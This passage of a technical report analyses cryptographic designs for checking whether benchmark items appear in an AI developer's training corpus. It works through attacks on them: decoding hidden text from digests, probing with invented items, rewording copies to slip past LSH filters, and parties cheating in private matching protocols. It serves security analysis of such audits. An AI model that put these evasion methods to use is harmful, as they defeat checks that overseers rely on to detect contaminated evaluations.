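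Password systems add a different random value, called a salt, to each password before hashing. That would not work here, because digests with different salts cannot be compared. A single public salt for all digests would only prevent attackers from hashing their guesses before the audit.

### From a near-copy to the exact text

Eval outputs a single bit, but whoever runs it can see the intermediate results. With the syndrome design or the peelable table of Fleischhacker and colleagues, an evaluator who has the digests of two close strings learns exactly where the strings differ and which string has the 1 at each of those positions. An evaluator who also has one of the strings can work out the other.

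The result is a list of occupied positions, which the holder can turn back into text one word at a time. About 70 trillion possible shingles map to each position, so a position alone does not identify its shingle. But neighbouring shingles share four words, so a holder who knows one shingle needs only one new word to get the next. If the holder guesses that a question contains "which of the following is", it can try each of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary as the next word and check whether the new shingle maps to an occupied position. The right word always passes, and the chance that any wrong word also passes is about 0.1%. Repeating this in both directions restores the text.

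If an owner tries to make a leaked benchmark usable again by changing the numbers in its questions, a developer that has the old questions and the new digests can compute the new questions.

### Rebuilding a string from yes-or-no answers

Hiding Eval's intermediate results would not be enough to protect x. The proof by Holmgren and colleagues that digests need at least log₂ C(n, t) bits includes a procedure that recovers x from verdicts alone, starting with a string y at distance exactly t from x.

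1. Flip bit i of y, hash the result and compare it with the digest of x.
2. If x and y differed at position i, the distance falls to t − 1 and the verdict is "close".
3. If they agreed there, the distance rises to t + 1 and the verdict is "far".
4. Repeat for all n positions.

In the proof, y is a random string that rarely lies at the right distance. An attacker with a near-copy can find a string at that distance much more easily, by flipping bits of the near-copy one after another until the verdict changes from "close" to "far". The last string before the change is at distance exactly t.

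The procedure needs only correct verdicts, so it works against every hash for the exact threshold query. Robustness helps the attacker because it makes the verdicts reliable on the strings the attacker constructs. With 2³² positions, the procedure as stated takes 4.3 billion evaluations, but an attacker who extends a known phrase word by word needs fewer than five million.

### Digests that decode without a near-copy

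When shingle sets are sparse, the attacker doesn't need a near-copy of the text. A 100-word text has 96 shingles, so it lies at distance 96 from the empty set, whose bit string is all zeros. At t = 100, that is close enough for the empty set to serve as the near-copy. The empty set's syndrome is zero, so the text's syndrome is also the syndrome of the difference between the two. Running the decoder on it once returns all 96 positions.

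An owner who receives digests of a corpus's 100-word windows can decode every window. A third-party evaluator can decode every benchmark item as well. At this threshold, digests hide barely more than the lists of positions would, and they are more than twice as long.

An attacker who sees only the verdicts can again test whether a hidden text contains a certain five-word phrase, by hashing the phrase followed by four random words. This nine-word probe has five shingles, and only the first can plausibly occur in the text. The distance is 96 + 5 − 2 = 99 if it does, which gives the verdict "close", and 101 if it doesn't, which gives "far".

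Fleischhacker and colleagues use the same effect to prove their lower bound on digest length. In their proof, Alice encodes a message as a string with t − 1 ones and sends Bob only its digest. Bob can read any symbol of the message by comparing the digest with strings that contain a single 1.

The overlapping-samples design answers only the gap version and has no decoder, but it also leaks sparse texts. Each entry of its digest is an ordinary hash of the bits at some subset of the positions. Anyone can compute the hash for a subset whose bits are all 0, and if the entry matches, the text has no shingle at any of those positions. With the random subsets of Holmgren and colleagues and the constants from their proof, each position belongs to more than 1,000 subsets. For an empty position, almost 90% of these subsets contain none of the text's 96 shingles, so an attacker can rule out practically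 every empty position.

### Lower thresholds and denser strings

If t is below 96, the empty set is too far away, so the attacker must already know part of the text. A guess that contains only correct shingles needs at least 96 − t of them.

| Threshold t | Isolated word changes tolerated | Shingles the attacker must know | Length if they form one passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0 | none |
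| 50 | 5 | 46 | 50 words |
| 20 | 2 | 76 | 80 words |
| 10 | 1 | 86 | 90 words |

At t = 50, someone who knows half of a text can compute the other half. Someone could realistically know half, since corpora are full of form letters, licence terms and quoted articles. Lower thresholds protect the text better but let a developer hide a copy with fewer changes.

Even the protection in the table depends on the attacker's computing power. At t = 50, a Reed–Solomon syndrome has 3,200 bits, while an optimally packed list of 96 positions needs about 2,574 bits. The syndrome therefore probably determines the text, although the decoder cannot recover it. The robustness proofs don't cover how hard it would be to recover the text by other means.

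Strings in which about half the bits are 1 lie far from the all-zeros string, but they are safe only if the threshold t is small. The 1,024-bit SimHash fingerprints from the previous section needed a t of about 430, and about one random string in six million lies that close to a given fingerprint. An attacker can try random strings until one gets the verdict "close", then use further verdicts to recover the whole fingerprint. The attacker still doesn't have the text, but can now measure how similar any guess is to it, even when the guess is well beyond the threshold.

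### What secure sketches assume

Secure sketches, which also use syndromes, are meant to let someone with a near-copy recover the original. A typical use is fingerprint scanning, where scans of the same finger differ slightly. The sketch protects the original from everyone else only if the original is unpredictable enough.

Cryptographers measure this by min-entropy, which is k bits if the best guess is right with probability 2^−k. *Property-Preserving Hashing for ℓ1-Distance Predicates* restates the relevant lemma, which is due to Dodis and colleagues. Seeing m bits of digest lowers the average min-entropy by at most m bits. (Holmgren and colleagues print the inequality the wrong way round but use it correctly.)

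For a uniformly random string of 1,000 bits and t = 50, a BCH syndrome takes 500 bits and a tag 256, so the lemma guarantees that at least 244 bits of min-entropy remain. That makes guessing the string infeasible for anyone without a near-copy.

English text is much more predictable. A common rough estimate is one bit of information per character, or 600 bits for a 100-word item, and the item's min-entropy may be lower. The digest at t = 100 has about 6,700 bits, so the lemma guarantees nothing. Keeping a safety margin of 128 bits after a 256-bit tag would limit the syndrome to 216 bits. A Reed–Solomon syndrome takes 64 bits per unit of t, so t could be at most 3, which is too small to tolerate even one replaced word in the middle of the item.

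Failing this test doesn't prove that an attack exists, because the lemma gives only a lower bound. But a digest that fails would need some other source of secrecy, such as a key.

### Keys, randomness and obfuscation

Encrypting the digests, as Holmgren and colleagues describe, protects them from a thief who lacks the key but not from the evaluator, who needs the key to run Eval.

A key could hide more from a third-party evaluator if it controlled the encoding. *Property-Preserving Hashing for ℓ1-Distance Predicates* recommends something similar for images. Its hash assigns a random number to each pixel, and the paper advises never storing these numbers on the server, which can compare digests without them. For text, the developer and the owner could share a secret key that determines which position each shingle maps to. The evaluator could still decode the positions but could not look up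 the corresponding shingles. Missed copies would remain impossible, because the syndrome design rules them out even when the developer knows the whole function.

This arrangement fails if either party gives the evaluator the key, even after the audit. It also leaves patterns in the data, because the same shingle always maps to the same position. The evaluator can count how often each position occurs in the corpus and match the most frequent ones with the most common English phrases. Codebreakers attack simple substitution ciphers in the same way. An owner that runs the comparison itself would have the key and learn everything.

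The paper on ℓ1 distance also proposes splitting each digest among several servers that would run Eval jointly. It leaves the design to future work, and any such scheme would depend on the servers not colluding.

The randomised hash by Holmgren and colleagues does not remedy guessing, because it still outputs the syndrome Px unencrypted, so a sparse text can be decoded as before. It replaces the tag with randomly chosen bits of an encoded version of x, which reveal still more. With 2³² positions and λ = 128, there would be about a million of these bits, and storing them with their locations would take more than four megabytes for a 100-word item. Someone who has seen h(x) also knows which bits it contains and can construct a distant string that falsely matches it.

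Holmgren and colleagues mention obfuscation as a heuristic workaround. It would hide the decoder's list as well as the key, but even perfect obfuscation would not stop the nine-word probes, because they use only verdicts. At t = 100, recovering an item would take a few million evaluations instead of one decoding.

Any effective fix must therefore limit how many verdicts a party can obtain on texts of its choice. That requires either a trusted service that counts requests or an interactive protocol that performs the comparison.

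### Two claims of secrecy from 2025

*Property-Preserving Hashing for ℓ1-Distance Predicates* leaves provable hiding to future work but offers two pieces of evidence that its digests are hard to invert. Trying every possible image would take q^n attempts, where q is the number of brightness levels and n is the number of pixels. In an experiment with 1,000 random images of 28 × 28 pixels, changing one pixel by one level altered an average of 2,004.4 of the digest's roughly 2,007 coefficients, about as many as replacing the image with an unrelated one.

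Neither result rules out a faster attack, and for dark images one follows from the paper's own algebra. The hash represents an image as a polynomial whose degree is the sum of all pixel values, and the digest keeps the coefficients up to degree t. If the sum is at most t, the digest contains the whole polynomial, and factoring it reveals every pixel. With the experiment's setting of t = 2,007, this would expose an otherwise black image with seven white pixels. Sparse shingle sets have the same weakness, and the apparent randomness of the coefficients does not prevent it.

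*Privacy-Preserving Hamming Distance Computation with Property-Preserving Hashing* (Zhao, 2025) makes a stronger claim. It presents a hash that lets anyone estimate the distance between two strings from their digests, with a proof that the digests reveal essentially nothing else. For each input position, the hash function specifies two disjoint public sets of r digest positions, one for the value 0 and one for the value 1. To hash x, one writes a 1 at every digest position in the sets that correspond to its bits. The paper sets r in proportion to log n and the digest length in proportion to n log n. Zhao describes this as compression, although n log n is greater than the input length n.

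A small example shows that these digests reveal almost the whole input. Suppose n = 1,000, r = 10 and the digest has 10,000 bits, about 63% of which will be 1. Of an input bit's two sets, the one for its true value always contains only 1s, and the other does so by chance about 1% of the time. Anyone with the digest can therefore read about 990 of the 1,000 input bits directly.

The same test contradicts the theorem. Zhao states that nobody can efficiently distinguish the digest of a uniformly random string from that of a string drawn from any other distribution with enough min-entropy. Strings whose first ten bits are 0 and whose other 990 bits are random have 990 bits of min-entropy, yet checking the ten sets for those zeros identifies the distribution more than 99.9% of the time.

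The proof goes wrong in the step from the claim that no bit takes either value with probability above 1 − 2^−λ to the conclusion that every bit is within 2^−λ of a fair coin toss. A bit that is 0 in 99% of cases satisfies the claim but is far from a fair coin toss. The claim is also false, since a distribution can have high min-entropy overall while some bits never change. Zhao attributes the definition of secrecy to Fleischhacker and colleagues, but their paper defines only robustness, and their hash is deterministic.

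### Invented benchmark items

Even if the digests leaked nothing, the verdicts could expose the corpus. A benchmark owner can submit items that are not real questions, such as passages from novels, to learn which novels the developer used. A journalist or a regulator might welcome that information, but a rival could use the same method to find out which exclusive sources the developer has licensed.

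An owner that knows part of a private document can also use audits to learn the next word. If it knows 49 consecutive words, which contain 45 shingles, it builds an item from those shingles and 51 candidates for the next shingle, each ending in a different word. A 100-word window of the corpus that contains the known words and the next one is at distance 100 from the item if a candidate is right and 102 if none is. At t = 100, the verdict therefore shows whether the next word is among the 51. A benchmark of 981 such items covers a vocabulary of 50,000 words, and a second audit with six items identifies the word. The method assumes that the known passage is distinctive, because a match anywhere in the corpus produces the same verdict.

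The evaluator could reduce the leak by reporting less. For a benchmark of 1,000 items, the owner learns at most about ten bits per audit if the evaluator reports only the number of matches, and at most one bit if it reports only whether there was any match. But then an honest owner would not know which questions to replace.

Another option is to inspect the items. A reader would easily recognise items assembled from unrelated shingles, though an item copied from a novel could pass as a reading-comprehension question. The developer cannot inspect the items without seeing the benchmark. If there is no encoding key, or the evaluator has it, the evaluator can inspect them by decoding the owner's digests at t = 100, but the owner sent digests to keep the evaluator from reading the questions.

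## Measured running times and the cost of checking a whole corpus

A robust hash is useful for an audit only if the developer can hash the corpus and the evaluator can finish the comparisons. The papers that introduced the Hamming-distance designs give proofs and asymptotic complexity but no measured running times, and there appears to be no public implementation of a complete design. The nearest evidence is from a related hash for images and from software that decodes syndromes.

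### Timings for an image hash

*Property-Preserving Hashing for ℓ1-Distance Predicates* compares two pictures, x and y, by their pixel values. It adds up the amounts by which y is brighter than x, and separately the amounts by which x is brighter than y. The pictures count as close if both sums are below about t/2.

The hash assigns each pixel i a random nonzero number a_i, modulo a prime p larger than the number of pixels. A pixel with value x_i contributes the factor (1 − a_i z)^(x_i) to the polynomial whose lowest coefficients form the digest. Eval divides one polynomial by the other, which cancels everything the two pictures have in common. For the pixel values (2, 1, 0, 4) and (3, 0, 1, 4), dividing the second polynomial by the first leaves (1 − a₁z)(1 − a₃z)/(1 − a₂z). The numerator's degree, 2, is the total increase in pixel values from the first picture to the second, and the denominator's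 degree, 1, is the total decrease. Eval recovers both degrees with the extended Euclidean algorithm and outputs "close" if both are small enough, with a safety margin δ on the total decrease.

For a close pair, the recovered degrees are correct whatever the numbers a_i are, so nobody can make this hash miss a close copy. For distant pairs, the paper only conjectures, with support from simulations, that Eval wrongly outputs "close" with probability about p^−δ. With δ = 3 and colour images of 224 × 224 pixels, that is less than 2^−51. But the estimate covers only images chosen without regard to the a_i, so the hash does not protect a developer against a benchmark owner who looks for false matches.

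The implementation is in Python and ran on a standard Apple M3 processor. Processing the larger images whole was too slow, so the program cut them into 1,000 blocks and compared them block by block.

| Image | Change allowed | Threshold per block | Hashing, seconds per block | Comparison, seconds per block | Comparison, whole image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 × 28, grey, one block | 1% | 2,007 | 0.2596 | 0.0784 | 0.08 seconds |
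| 224 × 224, colour | 1% | 384 | 0.0235 | 0.0128 | 13 seconds |
| 224 × 224, colour | 3.5% | 1,336 | 0.0386 | 0.0489 | 49 seconds |
| 224 × 224, colour | 14% | 5,280 | 0.0847 | 0.2651 | 4.4 minutes |

The paper's abstract gives the slowest comparison as 0.2641 seconds. The 1% comparisons used pairs too far apart to match, which are the slowest to compare and make up nearly all of an audit.

In theory, the comparison time grows with t². But between the second row and the last, the threshold t grew 14-fold and the time grew only 21-fold, while quadratic growth would have been about 190-fold. Python's overhead for each step, rather than the arithmetic, probably took up most of the time, so a compiled program should be much faster.

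### Decoding syndromes for Hamming distance

Software for the slow part of the syndrome design already exists. It was written for set reconciliation, in which two computers with nearly identical sets exchange short sketches to find the elements that differ. PinSketch, one of the standard methods, uses the syndrome of a binary BCH code as its sketch. Harmon and Reyzin's *PinSketch (the BCH-based secure sketch) has been implemented in C++* provides a program whose encoding and decoding times are sublinear in n. This matters for the shingle encoding, where n is 2³² but a 100-word text has only 96 ones. An owner that runs the comparison itself would need little more than this program and an ordinary hash.

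The published measurements of PinSketch give its speed only relative to other methods. *Practical Rateless Set Reconciliation* (2024) compared it on one processor core with a newer method based on peeling, which decoded 10 to 10 million times faster, depending on the size of the difference between the two sets. The paper attributes the gap to PinSketch's quadratic decoding time.

At t = 100, the main decoding step needs about t² = 10,000 multiplications, which take roughly 10 microseconds at a billion per second. Finding the positions of the differences takes longer. *Toward Optimal Time-Space Tradeoffs for Set Reconciliation* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the full decoding time as proportional to t² log n, which would be about 320 microseconds here. An evaluator could skip finding the positions for almost all distant pairs if each digest included one more 32-bit syndrome value. The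 main step always predicts this extra value correctly for a close pair, but only about once in four billion times for a distant pair. Ten microseconds is therefore a plausible target for good compiled code, but nobody has measured it.

PinSketch recovers every difference of up to t positions. The faster methods can fail on some inputs, so they would not be safe substitutes. The decoding guarantee of Xu and colleagues assumes that the differing elements are random. They also prove that no sketch in a broad class with constant-time updates can guarantee error-free recovery if its size depends only on the number of differences. *Linear Set Reconciliation with O(d) Additive Redundancy* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that decodes in nearly linear time, but only for inputs fixed before the sketch's randomness is drawn. A developer who knew the random choices could look for an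 edit that the decoder fails to recover.

### A quadrillion comparisons

Suppose the corpus has 10¹³ tokens (the word fragments that language models process) and the developer hashes a window starting at every tenth token. That gives 10¹² windows, so with 1,000 benchmark items the evaluator has to make 10¹⁵ comparisons.

| Time per comparison | Basis | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 seconds | the Python image hash, with thresholds of about 300 | 317,000 core-years |
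| 320 microseconds | full syndrome decoding, estimated | 10,000 core-years |
| 10 microseconds | main decoding step only, estimated | 317 core-years |

On 10,000 cores, the slowest case would take almost 32 years and the fastest about 12 days. At an assumed three cents per core-hour, they would cost about $83 million and $83,000 respectively. A large developer or a government institute could therefore afford the audit if the estimate of 10 microseconds holds, but could not afford it at any speed measured so far.

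The assumed corpus size is nearly eight times the 1.3 trillion tokens of the open Zyda corpus, and the costs are proportional to it. Windows start every ten tokens, or about 7.5 English words, so some window starts within four words of the start of any copied item. With t = 100, the formula for overlapping windows then gives a tolerance of nine replaced words. Doubling the spacing would halve the costs but reduce the tolerance to eight.

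Hashing takes less computation than comparing. When the window moves by seven or eight words, about 15 shingles enter or leave it. Because the syndrome is linear, the developer can update the previous window's syndrome with about 3,000 multiplications. Doing this for all 10¹² windows takes about 35 core-days, plus the time for the tags.

Storage is a bigger burden. At 6,700 bits each, the digests fill about 840 terabytes, compared with about 45 for the text itself. Sending them over a connection of 10 gigabits per second would take almost eight days. The evaluator can avoid storing them all by comparing each digest with all 1,000 items as it arrives and then discarding it. A binary code, which is enough when the owner runs the comparison, roughly halves the digest size. With the peelable table, using the parameters that Fleischhacker and colleagues choose and λ = 128, one digest at t = 100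 takes about eight megabytes, and the digests for the whole corpus would fill about eight exabytes.

### Why a filter brings back the missed copies

An LSH avoids most of these comparisons by looking up identical bands. A property-preserving hash (PPH) has no such index, because the digests of close inputs can look completely different. The detection algorithm in *Property-Preserving Hashing for ℓ1-Distance Predicates* therefore tries every image in the database.

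Filtering pairs with locality-sensitive hashing (LSH) before running Eval makes the audit fast. The developer sends a MinHash signature along with each digest, and the evaluator runs Eval only on pairs whose signatures match in at least one band. However, the combined system misses every copy that the LSH filter drops.

The table below shows the tradeoff for 100-word items at t = 100. It assumes that unrelated texts have a similarity of 0.01, or about two shared shingles. This is pessimistic because most unrelated texts share none. The last column assumes that a developer who knows the hash functions tries two million rewordings of an item, and that the formula for random functions also predicts how many of these escape detection.

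| Filter | Comparisons left | Time at 10 microseconds each | Copies with ten changed words that reach Eval | Word changes needed to hide a copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10¹⁵ | 317 core-years | 100% | 11 |
| 100 bands of 2 | 10¹³ | 3 core-years | 99.997% | 9 |
| 32 bands of 4 | 320 million | 53 minutes | 27% | 3 |
| 20 bands of 5 | 2 million | 20 seconds | 6% | 2 |

With 20 bands of 5, about one in 5,700 rewordings with two changed words shares no band with the original. A developer could find one almost immediately, and the robust hash behind the filter would not help. The loosest filter may be a reasonable compromise, since it gives up little protection and cuts the comparisons by a factor of 100. But its guarantee is statistical, and a developer with more computing time could find a way to evade it with fewer than nine changes.

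The LSH variants that never miss a close pair would avoid this problem. An adversary can slow them down, but a delay matters less in an audit than a missed copy, because the evaluator would notice the delay and could investigate its cause.

### An exact index for sparse text

For the shingle encoding at t = 100, an evaluator can avoid trying every pair, but the method exploits the leak described in the previous section. The evaluator decodes each of the 10¹² digests once into its list of positions, which takes about ten core-years in total, and then searches the lists for positions that also occur in the benchmark. Any window within distance 100 of a 100-word item shares at least 46 shingles with it, so this search cannot miss the window.

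But if the developer accepts that the evaluator can read the positions, it has no reason to send digests. It could send the position of each shingle in the corpus once, in order, without cutting the text into windows. At four bytes per word, the positions take up 30 terabytes, less than the text itself. The evaluator looks up each position in a table of the benchmark's 96,000 shingles and counts the matches in every stretch of 100 words. At ten nanoseconds per lookup, the search takes about one core-day.

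This simple method computes the same distance from the same bit strings as the robust hash, so it gives the same verdicts and is equally immune to a developer who knows the encoding. At t = 100, the robust hash hides no more of the corpus than this method does, yet it takes thousands of times more computing time, even if the evaluator decodes each digest only once. At lower thresholds, its digests can no longer be decoded on their own, so they protect the text better, but the evaluator must again try every pair. At t = 50, which tolerates five isolated word changes, the main decoding step needs a quarter as many operations as at t = 100, and the comparisons take about 79 core-years.

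### Search that stays correct for adaptive queries

Researchers have also tried to make the index itself robust. In January 2026, *Efficient Algorithms For Adversarially Robust Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search* described several search structures that stay correct even when an adversary chooses each query after seeing the earlier answers. The adversary also chooses the stored strings, has unlimited computing power, and may know the program but not its random choices. A structure fails if it gives even one wrong answer in Q queries.

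The paper's first method picks uniformly at random from the stored strings within distance r of the query, so the answer depends only on which strings are close and reveals nothing about the hash functions. The method is slow if many strings lie just beyond distance r, because the search has to discard them.

A second method works for any stored data. It divides the strings into groups and checks only whether each group contains a close string. To do this, the program counts how many of many independent LSH structures find one, and adds random noise to the count so that the adversary cannot learn about any single structure. If a group appears to contain a match, the program searches it exhaustively. A third method divides the range between r and cr into narrow rings and looks for one in which the first method is fast.

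This robustness requires much more computation. Suppose the structure stores 10¹² windows and unrelated texts are about twice the threshold distance apart. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, an ordinary LSH search takes about 10⁴ steps per query, the second method 16 million and the third about 4 million. The constants are also large. For 1,000 queries and a failure probability of 0.1%, the parameters printed for the third method require tens of trillions of copies of the search structure for each ring. The paper leaves a practical implementation to future work.

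This adversary is weaker than a developer who hashes its own corpus and therefore knows the random choices. The guarantee would apply only if the developer gave its texts to a trusted service that did all the hashing.

A stronger result in the paper's appendix would hold even if the hash functions were public. It uses enough hash tables that, with high probability, the structure answers every possible query correctly, which leaves no failing query for someone who knows the functions to find. In an audit, the structure would store the benchmark items, and the corpus windows would be the queries. Someone would have to draw the hash functions after the owner had fixed the benchmark.

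Making the hashing adversarially robust multiplies the number of tables by roughly d, the length of the strings. The strings here have 2³² positions, but at most 96 of them can be ones, which reduces the factor from an impractical 2³² to about 1,800. With the simple bit-sampling LSH, 1,000 stored items then require about 57,000 tables. Looking up each window in all of them would take more steps than comparing it with the 1,000 items one by one. The index would take fewer steps only for benchmarks of more than about three million items.

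## Private matching protocols and secure enclaves that avoid exchanging digests

Anyone who holds a digest can test guesses against it. This leak disappears if no party receives a digest. In a private matching protocol, the developer and the benchmark owner compute the verdicts together by exchanging encrypted or masked messages. A secure enclave is a sealed computer that processes both parties' texts and releases only an agreed result.

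### What fuzzy private set intersection computes

Private set intersection (PSI) lets two parties find the items their secret sets have in common. Fuzzy PSI finds close pairs instead of identical ones. For Hamming distance, each party inputs a set of ℓ-bit strings, and they agree on a threshold t. One party, the receiver, learns which pairs of strings are within distance t, but learns nothing about the sender's remaining strings except how many there are. The sender learns only the size of the receiver's set.

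In a contamination check, the benchmark owner should be the receiver, because a developer that received the matches could look up the matching passages in its own corpus and learn the questions.

The owner can still submit invented items, but every test requires the developer's cooperation, so the developer can cap the number of tests. A cap of 1,000 would prevent the owner from recovering a hidden text with millions of probes, but not from using 981 invented items to narrow down the next word of a known passage (see the section on leakage).

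### Turning distance into an inner product

In *Assumption-Free Fuzzy PSI via Predicate Encryption*, Blass and Noubir start by replacing every 0 in the strings with −1. In the inner product of two strings, each position where they agree then contributes 1 and each position where they differ contributes −1, so strings of length ℓ at distance d have inner product ℓ − 2d. For example, 101 and 100 become (1, −1, 1) and (1, −1, −1), whose inner product is 3 − 2 × 1 = 1.

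The protocol combines this with predicate encryption, in which each ciphertext and each key has an associated vector, and a key decrypts a ciphertext only if the inner product of their vectors is zero. To test for distance d, the sender appends 1 to its vector and the receiver appends −(ℓ − 2d). The inner product is then zero exactly when the distance is d.

1. The developer encrypts the string of each corpus window and sends the ciphertexts in shuffled order.
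2. The owner obtains t keys for each benchmark item, one for each distance from 0 to t − 1.
3. The owner tries every key on every ciphertext. A successful decryption reveals the window's bit string and its distance from the item.

A trusted authority normally issues the keys, but here the developer holds the master key and must not see the items. The parties therefore use oblivious transfer. For each position in the owner's string, the developer offers two sets of key components, one for −1 and one for 1. The owner receives the set that matches its string and learns nothing about the other set, and the developer does not learn which set the owner chose.

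The protocol finds every close pair and makes no assumptions about how the strings are distributed. Communication grows only with the sum of the set sizes, counting each of the owner's strings about t times, but computation grows with the product of the set sizes.

### Adding up masked bits

Aid organisations need to find people who have registered with more than one of them, though names and birth dates often contain errors. *xDup* (Rausch, Chatel and Lueks, 2026) proposes a system for this built on otFPSI, a fuzzy PSI protocol that uses oblivious transfer for the comparison. The protocol can also be applied to a benchmark item and a corpus window.

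1. For each position, the developer picks a random mask, a number modulo ℓ + 1. Through an oblivious transfer, the owner receives the mask itself if the two bits agree and the mask plus 1 if they differ.
2. Each party adds up its numbers. The owner's total exceeds the developer's by exactly the distance, but neither total alone reveals anything about it.
3. The developer prepares a table with the correct verdict for every total the owner might have. The owner fetches the entry for its own total through another oblivious transfer.

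Suppose the owner has 101, the developer has 100, and the masks are 2, 3 and 1 modulo 4. The owner receives 2, 3 and 2. These values total 7 and the masks total 6, which are 3 and 2 modulo 4, so the distance is 3 − 2 = 1.

The owner learns one bit per pair, but not the distance or the window's string. The result is exact. The amounts of computation and data exchanged do not depend on the threshold, but both grow with the product of the set sizes.

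In the full xDup system, two servers run the protocol for the organisations. Each organisation splits its strings into two random-looking shares and sends one share to each server. The organisations can then go offline while the servers compare the strings without being able to read them.

| Protocol | Set sizes | Bits | Threshold | Processor threads | Time | Data exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
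| Blass and Noubir | 1,024 and 1,024 | 32 | 16 | 192 | 26 minutes | 511 MB |
| Blass and Noubir | 131,072 and 128 | 16 | 8 | 192 | 94 minutes | 285 MB |
| Blass and Noubir | 131,072 and 128 | 32 | 16 | 192 | 6.1 hours | 589 MB |
| otFPSI | 4,096 and 4,096 | 511 | 31 | 1 per party | 4.5 minutes | 10.1 GiB |
| otFPSI | 1,048,576 and 1 | 511 | 31 | 1 per party | 15.6 seconds | 649 MiB |
| xDup with two servers | 131,072 and 2,048 | 511 | 132 | 1 per server | 179 minutes (estimate) | 456 GiB (estimate) |

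The third and fourth rows both involve 16.8 million pairs. otFPSI handled them far faster, even though its strings were 16 times as long, but it exchanged about 18 times as much data. The settings in the third row are useful only for timing, because about 43% of random pairs of 32-bit strings differ in fewer than 16 bits.

### Parties who deviate from the protocol

The security proofs for both protocols assume semi-honest parties, who follow the instructions but try to learn what they can from the messages. An audit cannot rely on this assumption when the developer has something to hide. In otFPSI, such a developer could fill the verdict table with "far", and the owner could not detect this. In Blass and Noubir's protocol, it could supply faulty key components so that every decryption fails. A developer can also submit false digests of a robust hash, but it cannot influence the verdicts after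 handing them over.

The owner can also cheat. If it fetches the table entry 100 places below its own total, it learns whether the distance lies between 100 and t + 100, so it could look for much looser matches than the parties agreed on.

Rajore and colleagues point out that the most efficient cryptographic protocols typically rely on semi-honest behaviour, though some others do not. The two-server version of xDup tolerates malicious organisations, because they can only submit strings and collect results, but both servers must follow the protocol and must not collude. In an audit, two independent institutes could run the servers.

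### Fitting a text into 511 bits

otFPSI needs more resources as strings get longer, so it cannot handle the shingle encoding, whose strings are about eight million times as long as those in xDup. Rausch and colleagues instead compress each record into 511 bits, each from a separate MinHash function. They tested this on North Carolina voter records with realistic errors added. At a threshold of 132, the comparison missed 0.57% of duplicates and wrongly flagged 0.098% of new records.

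The same method also applies to the five-word shingles of a 100-word benchmark item. Two texts with Jaccard similarity s differ in each bit with probability (1 − s)/2. After five isolated word changes, s is about 0.59 and about 106 bits differ, so a threshold of 132 bits catches the copy about 99.8% of the time. After seven changes, the same threshold misses about two-thirds of copies. Unrelated texts differ in about 255 bits and would practically never match, even in a quadrillion comparisons.

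These rates assume that nobody wrote the text with the hash functions in mind. As with SimHash, a developer that knows the functions could evade the comparison, so the parties would need to draw new ones for each audit, and the developer would have to recompute all its fingerprints. xDup's unoptimised Python program takes three milliseconds per record, so recomputing fingerprints for the 10¹² windows assumed in the previous section would take about 94 core-years.

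### A tiny benchmark and a huge corpus

Comparing those 10¹² windows with 1,000 items requires 10¹⁵ comparisons. In the largest one-item test, otFPSI took about 15 microseconds and 649 bytes per comparison. Rausch and colleagues confirm that both figures' totals grow in proportion to the number of pairs. At that rate, the full job would take each party about 470 core-years, not far from the 317 core-years estimated for comparing syndrome digests without a filter. This extrapolates about 60 million times beyond their largest test.

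The traffic is the larger obstacle. It comes to about 650 petabytes, more than 700 times the size of the digests, and would take over 16 years to transfer at 10 gigabits per second. At an assumed one cent per gigabyte, it would cost about $6.5 million.

The protocol by Blass and Noubir would exchange perhaps a tenth as much data, but it needs too much computing time. For 512-bit strings and a threshold of 16, Rausch and colleagues cite a run with 256 strings on each side that took 1,710 seconds on a machine with 192 virtual processors. At that rate, the audit would take about 160 million processor-years.

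Other protocols are designed for sets of very different sizes. *PEPSI* (2023) gives the example of checking a few hundred passwords against billions of leaked ones, and notes that in many efficient PSI protocols, communication grows with the size of the larger set. The PEPSI protocol finds only exact matches.

*Unbalanced Fuzzy Private Set Intersection for L∞ Distance* (Meng, Wang and colleagues) avoids this growth for one kind of fuzzy matching. The party with the larger set builds a table, and the other party uses private information retrieval to read only the entries it needs, without revealing which ones. When one set had about a million points and the other had 32, this reduced the data exchanged from 16,128 MB to 0.35 MB.

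However, L∞ distance is the largest difference in any single coordinate, so any two different bit strings are at distance 1. The method also requires the points in at least one of the sets to be a minimum distance apart. A corpus full of duplicates and overlapping windows would violate this, and a benchmark with several variants of one question might too. Singh, Jia and Kate (2026) describe strong assumptions about the input sets as a general weakness of fuzzy PSI.

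For Hamming distance, Bui and Cong (2025) present a protocol for sets of unequal size that needs up to 4.6 times less communication than its best predecessor. However, Rausch and colleagues consider it too inaccurate for their purpose because it compares samples of the bits. They also tested using LSH to turn fuzzy matching into exact matching, which standard PSI handles efficiently. The method found only 86.5% of duplicates, compared with 99.4% for their own system.

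Exact PSI could still reliably rule out some copies. Any window within distance 100 of a 100-word item contains at least 46 of the item's 96 shingles. The owner could privately look up all 96, and if fewer than 46 appear anywhere in the corpus, no such window exists. This check would also catch an item that a developer had split into three parts, since 88 of its shingles would survive. But a corpus of ten trillion tokens contains so many ordinary five-word phrases that many clean items would probably fail the check. Using longer shingles would reduce these false alarms, but the check would then tolerate fewer changed words.

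### How an enclave proves what it runs

Inside a secure enclave, texts can be compared directly instead of in disguised form. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how an enclave protects data from the company that operates the machine. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to derive a private signing key. The manufacturer also publishes certificates that authenticate the matching public keys. When an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, so an operator that inspects the memory sees only encrypted data.

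Encryption alone does not help if the program inside the enclave sends the data out. Remote attestation lets outsiders check which program is running.

1. As each layer of software loads, from the firmware to the application, the machine records a hash of it.
2. The chip signs a report containing these hashes, a fresh random number from the user and a public key for contacting the enclave.
3. The user checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the expected software.
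4. If everything matches, the user sends the data through a channel encrypted with the enclave's key.

A hash is informative only if users know which source code produced it. With reproducible builds, anyone can compile the public source code into exactly the same program and get the same hash. When two parties distrust each other, both check the report and approve the code before either uploads anything.

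### The double-blind pilot

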